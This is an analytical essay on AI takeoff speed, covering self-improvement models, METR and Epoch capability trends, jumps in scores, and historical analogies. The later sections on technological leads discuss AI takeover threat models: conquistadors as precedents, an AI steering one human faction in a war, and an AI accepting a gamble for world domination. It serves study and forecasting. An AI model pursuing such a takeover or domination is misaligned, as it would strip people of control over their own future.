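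Cunningham and colleagues compared the present strength of the feedback with the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They used an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. Each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They also found that the gain per point had been increasing, so they didn't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

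This result can be translated, very roughly, into the terms of the pile. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity from better AI / loss of productivity as research gets harder

If 15% is the gain needed to offset the growing difficulty, a gain of 9% gives a reproduction number of about 0.6. The formula for a pile below the threshold then implies that a lasting outside boost to research would eventually have about two and a half times its direct effect, which would be a substantial amplification but not an explosion.

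Ord also thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds the possibility credible, according to the interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

### Whether computing power limits the process

The calculation with r assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments, which the software can't produce. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

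A standard formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power, shows why σ matters:

research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research input rises about 270-fold. As σ approaches 1, the increase falls to about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. If σ is 0.5, research input only doubles, and as σ approaches zero, it hardly rises.

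In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, which would allow research to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced systems, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about zero. The data on wages and research computing were too limited to settle which model was right.

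Even the middle case raises the threshold considerably. When σ is 1, research input grows with the square root of A, so the earlier equation becomes

dR/dt = A^½ = R^(r/2)

Growth now speeds up only if r is above 2 rather than 1, so the dispute over chips matters at least as much as the dispute over r. The answer on chips probably depends on how many useful ideas researchers can test on small models, since a fixed stock of chips can support many small experiments but few very large ones.

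Besides chips, Cunningham and colleagues mention as possible bottlenecks a shortage of good training data and the parts of research that still need people because AI lacks the judgement to choose promising directions. They cite an argument that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from existing data, so a data shortage may not hold research back much.

If improving software alone can't sustain the process, a larger loop that includes chips might. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The history of chips gives some reason to think the larger loop could sustain itself. According to 80,000 Hours, yearly investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold.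 That is nearly five doublings of power for every doubling of investment. But companies have to build factories before they can make more chips, so each cycle of this larger loop would take longer.

### Where the likeness ends

Physics determines k, the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. One fission of uranium is much like another, so Fermi could measure how neutrons behaved and calculate the effect of adding another layer to the pile. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that AI would be different, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly and has to invent a new one each time. He thought one might still ask about an AI's average multiplication factor if improvements led to further improvements regularly enough.

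That average might not hold for long. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a method approaches its limits, so the reproduction number can rise above 1 for a while and then fall below it again. A new method could push it back up. Even an accurate estimate of r from the past decade may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

Ord goes further, arguing that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude an explosion, because whether growth continues to accelerate depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress. He treats returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

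It is also harder to tell which side of the threshold AI is on than it was for Fermi's reactor, where he could use neutron counters. In Burtsev's model, more money, staff and chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be very fast below the threshold, and it can be so slow just above it that nobody notices a change. A steep rise in test scores doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold.

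Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also turns half of the other's gains into gains of its own. A one-unit improvement at both companies then leads to a further 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 units at each. Together they are above the threshold of 1, although each would measure only 0.6 if it looked at its own research alone.

Greater efficiency also doesn't necessarily bring a matching gain in intelligence. Ord notes that equations like the one above describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more AI work. Developers could presumably use this labour to make smarter systems, but the equations don't show how much smarter. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI might become much better at narrow research tasks without improving much at the broad range of work that matters to the economy.

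### When self-improvement would produce a jump

Martin's 2020 essay separates the claim that self-improvement makes progress fast from the claim that it causes a sudden jump in progress. If an AI is better than people at everything, including AI research, it can probably improve AI very quickly. Present systems improve much more slowly, so the rate has to rise between now and then. The argument doesn't establish whether it rises gradually or all at once.

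Martin argued that a jump would require self-improvement to switch on abruptly. AI slightly below some level would run out of ideas after a few improvements, while AI slightly above it would keep finding more. He saw no good reason to assume this. Like Christiano, he expected AI that speeds up research a little to come before AI that speeds it up a lot. He added that, for a given difficulty of research, superhuman AI would arrive sooner in this gradual scenario because the acceleration would start earlier.

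Fermi's pile fits Martin's view better than its reputation suggests. The number of neutrons barely changed as k passed 1, but its growth would no longer level off. The number then doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for a person to follow. A chain reaction looks like a jump when it grows much faster than people can react, as it does in a bomb.

Yudkowsky replies that a pile just short of critical did exist before the critical one, but only about an hour earlier. A smooth approach doesn't help much if it is very short or if nobody knows what to look for.

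How abruptly self-improvement switches on may depend on the last few research tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's efficiency from its capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Suppose research requires many tasks in fixed proportions, people do whatever AI can't, and AI does its own share almost instantly. If AI can perform a share s of the work,

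speed of research = 1 / (1 − s)

The formula for how much AI speeds up research has the same form as the formula for a nuclear pile below the threshold. It implies that research goes twice as fast when AI can do half of the work, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The formula exaggerates the gain, since AI's share also takes time and computing power, but it shows why the last tasks to be automated matter so much.

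If AI learns the remaining research tasks one by one over several years, research will accelerate steeply but without a sudden jump. If those tasks all depend on a single ability that AI lacks, such as the judgement to choose good experiments, one breakthrough could take AI from doing 90% of the work to doing all of it. The speed of research would then jump from ten times the human rate to whatever the available chips allowed.

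## What AI's own record shows

Martin's argument starts from the claim that valuable technologies attract effort, which would rule out the low-effort case for AI. By late 2026 AI as a whole was certainly attracting effort. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be about $430 billion a year. That is more than 1% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak, although many of Nvidia's buyers are in other countries.

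Computing power is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier. In 2023 the yearly increase was about sixfold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The lead changes often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a version of Google's Gemini 4 first in late October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it by mid-November.

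Effort on this scale should break a jump into smaller steps, but only in the approaches that receive it. Nearly all the money goes into large language models, so these figures are weak evidence about neglected approaches such as Byrnes's brain-like AI. Effort is also still rising steeply. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, a mild version of the sudden surge in spending that Christiano said would make a jump more likely.

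### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people took. The system's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure.

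A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that a newly hired person could do in two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Somebody who already knows the project would also get much more done in two hours than a new hire.

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

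| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

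From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. The doubling time is 131 days if the period starts in 2023, and 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, if it starts in 2024.

Some of this acceleration may come from the test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model can cross this whole range by improving slightly. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the range, and OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was just above it, with a time horizon of 40 minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

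Some of the acceleration is real, though. Between o1 and Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every 100 days, and all of that growth was above the easy range. Even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its estimated range, the doubling time was about 140 days. The growth rate is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for these errors and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

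Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for a jump. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within two months a model had reached about 12. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12 between two releases two and a half months apart. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so Opus 4.6 was two or three months ahead of the trend. At the top of its estimated range it would be about 13 months ahead, but AI Impacts only counts jumps of at least ten years.

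The horizon can grow very fast without any dramatic change in the AI. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance h of making a fatal mistake for each minute that the task would take a person. Then

50% time horizon = 0.69 / h

If h is 1%, the horizon is 69 minutes. If h is 0.1%, it is about 11.5 hours. So when an AI's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per minute, its horizon grows tenfold. This can be called a small improvement, judging by reliability, or a huge one, judging by the horizon. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

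The horizons in the table are also much longer than those in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is a short period, but the slower growth suggests that METR's trend describes tidy tasks with clear goals better than it describes jobs.

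METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential for some abilities but that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

### Reasoning models and a change of pace

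Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has some capability C, that each test has some difficulty D, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A test has a high α if a slightly better model scores much higher on it. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

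Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies began developing reasoning models around that time. These models work through a problem at length before answering, a skill they learn through reinforcement learning, which is a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results, to check whether the change was real. On three of its four measures of progress, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't identify a precise growth rate.

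The higher starting level is the closest thing to a discontinuity in the broad measures. It also fits the pattern in AI Impacts' survey, where sharp changes in the rate of progress usually came with a jump. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it could have missed one because it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

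Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might make AI progress very fast in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate on METR's measure, with no very large jumps.

Lewis doubts that the index can show acceleration. Its units depend on assuming that every test's scores follow a curve of the same shape, and people design new tests to distinguish the models available at the time. If the new tests cover narrower ranges of ability, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slows. The same problem could affect METR's horizons, so their agreement with the index is weaker confirmation than it seems. Lewis accepts that the scores mostly rank models correctly, but not that they show how far apart the models are.

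Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later. METR estimated that it had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't judge the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

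A blogger called nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and received the same benefit. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. The industry as a whole didn't speed up twice. The published evidence fits both this explanation, in which one company caught up with another, and METR's, in which AI had begun to accelerate its own development by 2026.

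### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss shows the sharpest break of any of these records. It measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

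In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026. By mid-November the loss had fallen by about 0.12 since February, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

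The sevenfold figure depends partly on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as four to ten times. The figure also depends on an unusually flat starting period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also mentions two technical worries: OpenAI changed how it divides text into units during this period, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI's sample was small.

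In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied both the research accumulated in that time and computing power it had been unable to use. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. The loss has fallen by an average of about 0.05 a year since late 2022, so the recent rate is only three or four times the average.

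Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that the decline sped up less clearly that year. The two companies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a much sharper break at one company probably partly reflects that company's history.

An AI's capability also depends on more than the quality of its pretrained model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. When the loss did fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break in its trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which improves test results without changing the loss.

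### Why scores leap

Researchers had already argued over sudden leaps in test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed many tasks at which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper called such abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models.

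Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these leaps to the scoring. A test that counts only perfect answers gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has ten parts,

chance of a perfect answer = p^10

| Chance of getting one part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
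| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every token is right, a steady rise in p, the chance of getting each token right, barely changes the score for a long time and then raises it sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same answers, the models improved smoothly. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found some tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

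The formula is the same as for a technology whose value depends on the share of its components completed, with k equal to 10. So a leap that comes from the scoring can still matter. An engineer who needs a working program gets little from one with nine correct parts out of ten, so the strict score is the right one for that engineer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an ability can grow smoothly even when scores leap suddenly, but they didn't show that its usefulness grows smoothly too.

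The largest leap of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Under Epoch's formula, this rise in score could reflect a large or small gain in capability. Going from 1% to 70.3% requires α(C − D) to rise by about 5.5, which means capability has risen by 5.5 units if α is 1 but only 1.1 if α is 5. Scores on a narrow test can therefore go from nearly zero to nearly full marks while the models improve at their usual pace. Scores under 1% also hide any earlier progress, and the test was too new to have a trend. The 30-point gap between the two setups suggests that the tools around a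 model also matter a great deal.

### Mythos and the castle walls

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a leap with immediate effects. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into software, and started a programme worth more than $100 million to help organisations secure theirs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws. Its advantage at finding new flaws was unclear, because the number of flaws reported had risen along with the money spent looking for them.

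*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thinks the model fit the trend given its larger size, but that its cyber abilities had crossed a frightening threshold. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also calls this a threshold effect.

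AI's progress in cyber capabilities resembles the siege cannon more than the atomic bomb. Cannon improved gradually, but castles fell quickly once guns could damage walls faster than defenders could repair them. Similarly, a model seven months ahead of the trend can matter a great deal if that lead lets it attack software faster than defenders can repair it. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release, so it isn't certain that AI has reached that point.

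### From the olympiad to open problems

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano made directly comparable forecasts on one question, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should shift the odds between their views by about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. That is modest evidence, since both had thought the result unlikely. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

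The forecast tested how fast AI would improve more than whether it would improve in a sudden jump. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal, and its 2025 system scored 35. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but a slightly worse system did come before the one that reached the gold-medal score.

AI then went from solving contest problems to solving famous open problems in less than a year and a half. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a valuable idea that can take a very long time to find. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how hard certain formulas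 are to compute, which had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson discusses both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A count of famous math problems solved by AI would show a sharp jump, but it would do so even if AI's mathematical ability grew steadily, because a proof with a missing step doesn't count as a solution. Problems that people have failed to solve for decades may also be similarly difficult for an AI, in which case it would solve many of them at about the same time.

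The timing of the proofs is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. In October they had both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and Anthropic's model had found the main idea of its refutation ten days before OpenAI published. This is what one would expect in a crowded field, where rivals reach the same result almost together, unlike Andrew Wiles's seven years of working alone on Fermat's Last Theorem.

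The proofs also make it more plausible, though they don't establish, that large AI companies would find a new learning algorithm before a small group in a basement. A computer can check a proof, but a researcher who wants a new kind of AI has to choose a direction without knowing for months whether it was a good one. METR found the models weak at this sort of judgement.

### Guns, a faster trend or the bomb

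Most of this record fits the gun pattern. Each generation of models has been somewhat better than the last, several companies have competed throughout, and customers have paid for the imperfect versions. But AI has improved much faster. The figure of regularity for infantry weapons took more than 600 years to grow about 200,000-fold after the first handgonnes, while METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years after GPT-4.

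The shift to reasoning models in 2024 fits a change in growth rate, with a modest jump at the start. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 probably does too, although it may partly be one company catching up. Firearms may have gone through a similar change in the 1830s.

No AI advance so far fits the nuclear pattern. Opus 4.6 was a few months ahead of its trend and Mythos about seven months, while the atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead. Counting in years understates AI's jumps, because AI progresses so much in a year. A better reason to doubt the nuclear analogy is that unfinished nuclear weapons were worthless, whereas more than a billion people already use AI that falls well short of AGI. The closest case is ARC-AGI-3, where scores made a large leap from nothing, but that is a single narrow test, and the broad indexes show no break in 2026.

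The record therefore fits Christiano's view better on continuity and Yudkowsky's somewhat better on speed. But Yudkowsky never claimed that AI capabilities would jump before they approached human-level generality, so smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against his view.

AI's record from 2019 to 2026 can't count for much, because seven years is a short time. If AI had a constant 10% chance of a large jump each year, it would still have a 48% chance of going those seven years without one. With a 5% yearly chance, the figure is 70%. Seven years without a large jump is good evidence only against yearly chances of about 35% or more.

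A threshold may also leave no trace in the record before it is crossed. Physicists discovered fission by studying uranium, and no analysis of the slow improvement in chemical explosives would have revealed it. Similarly, language models' test scores can't show whether some other kind of AI would work far better, or whether AI will soon be able to sustain its own improvement.

Measurements of AI capability are also becoming less reliable at the high end, where they matter most. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained too few tasks of that length. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A jump in capability that began in one of those models might first appear in public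 as a score too high for the test to measure.

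## What a technological lead was worth, and whether the comparison carries over to AI

A technology can improve smoothly and still leave one side far ahead of another. The gap between two rivals depends on how fast the technology improves and how far behind the weaker side is:

size of the lead = (yearly improvement factor)^(years behind)

If weapons improve by 1% a year, a society 300 years behind will face weapons about 20 times as good as its own. METR's time horizon for AI grew 3.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a developer could be behind by the same factor after two years and four months. A twentyfold lead on a test needn't be worth as much as a twentyfold lead in weapons, but the calculation shows why a country might fear a fast takeoff even if it expects no discontinuity.

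A state would most fear a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from attack too.

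### Three conquests and the Musket Wars

Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that a small force can win control of a huge territory with only a moderate technological advantage. He was arguing against a simple model in which a conqueror needs more power than all its opponents combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, fled when the inhabitants rebelled, and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. After their victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

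Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and then ruled through him and later through puppet rulers, although resistance continued until 1572. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports that controlled much of the region's trade, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

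Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation for the Spanish conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home. He suggests that the Europeans also had more experience of conquest, since the Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He concludes that an AI that is better than its rivals might take over the world, even if it isn't enormously better.

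The main objection is that the Aztecs and Incas fell mostly because of disease. One reader, drawing on books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, pointed out that smallpox had wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. It had also killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to civil war. Africans had immunity to the same diseases, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

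Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would change the odds only tenfold. Tenochtitlán had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with, so a tenth of them would still have outnumbered him a hundred to one. But this argument works only if power falls in proportion to population, and an army that has lost most of its commanders is weaker than an intact one of the same size. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

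The role of local allies is a stronger reason to doubt that a few hundred men defeated millions. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army, and the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. The battle therefore doesn't show that European weapons let one man defeat a thousand. It is still remarkable that the Spaniards ended up in charge rather than their far more numerous allies.

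Kokotajlo thinks this makes the comparison with AI stronger. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. That is possible, but most of what we know about how the conquistadors managed their allies comes from the conquistadors themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered, so one should be wary of their stories about outwitting those people.

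Guns may have mattered less to the conquistadors' success than most people think. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo predicted that after further reading he would rank guns below steel armour, horses and steel weapons, although he put only 20% on that exact order.

New Zealand's Musket Wars are a better test of what guns were worth, because both sides were Māori. In 1821 Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi people, returned from a visit to England and Australia with several hundred muskets. He led devastating raids on tribes to the south that had few or none. Muskets hardly changed over this period, so his lead came from unequal access to them. Most of that lead had gone by the 1830s, after the surviving tribes bought muskets from traders.

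### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It had a weapon thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend, yet it didn't come to dominate the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed using the monopoly to achieve world domination.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and replaced its bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that it had fairly good air defences. The small number of American bombs supports the second view. The United States had built only nine by the end of its 1946 tests, and nine bombs of that size would have done much less damage than the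 German invasion.

American leaders also had reasons not to try. In an interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, said that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and that they didn't want another war or to be seen by the world as the aggressors.

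The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a huge technical jump doesn't always bring domination, but weaker evidence that it never can, because a less scrupulous government might have tried to dominate. One participant in the 2014 discussion added that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

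The monopoly was also short. Ord lists when the first five nuclear powers developed each kind of bomb.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Even measured to that later date, the American lead was only three years.

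Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. By one estimate they supplied 10,000 typewritten pages on the atomic bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved one or two years. In September 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research, at about the time American scientists first saw it. Soviet scientists also got a clue from American secrecy when they noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from American journals. The United States revealed perhaps the most valuable secret, that a bomb could work at all, when it bombed Hiroshima.

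Ord estimates that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. Rivals would be close behind, so the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety at the end. He concludes that researchers have to work on safety alongside capabilities. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, helped by many communist sympathisers abroad, but guesses that spying will remain very effective.

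Whether rivals would be close in capability depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves 3.6-fold a year, a rival two months behind has a system about four-fifths as good as the leader's, and a rival two years behind has one about one-thirteenth as good. In a faster takeoff, even two months could matter a great deal.

### How large a lead in AI would have to be

Some advocates of an AI race believe that a short lead would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

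Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a small lead in AI would be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level AI can dominate everyone at the level below. If progress is more continuous, the leader may have to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15 to dominate them. Such a lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal models, train their own on the leader's outputs or sabotage its data centres.

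Recent leads in AI have been small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Some of the narrowing on individual tests may have happened only because both countries' models were approaching full marks. But the best Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026.

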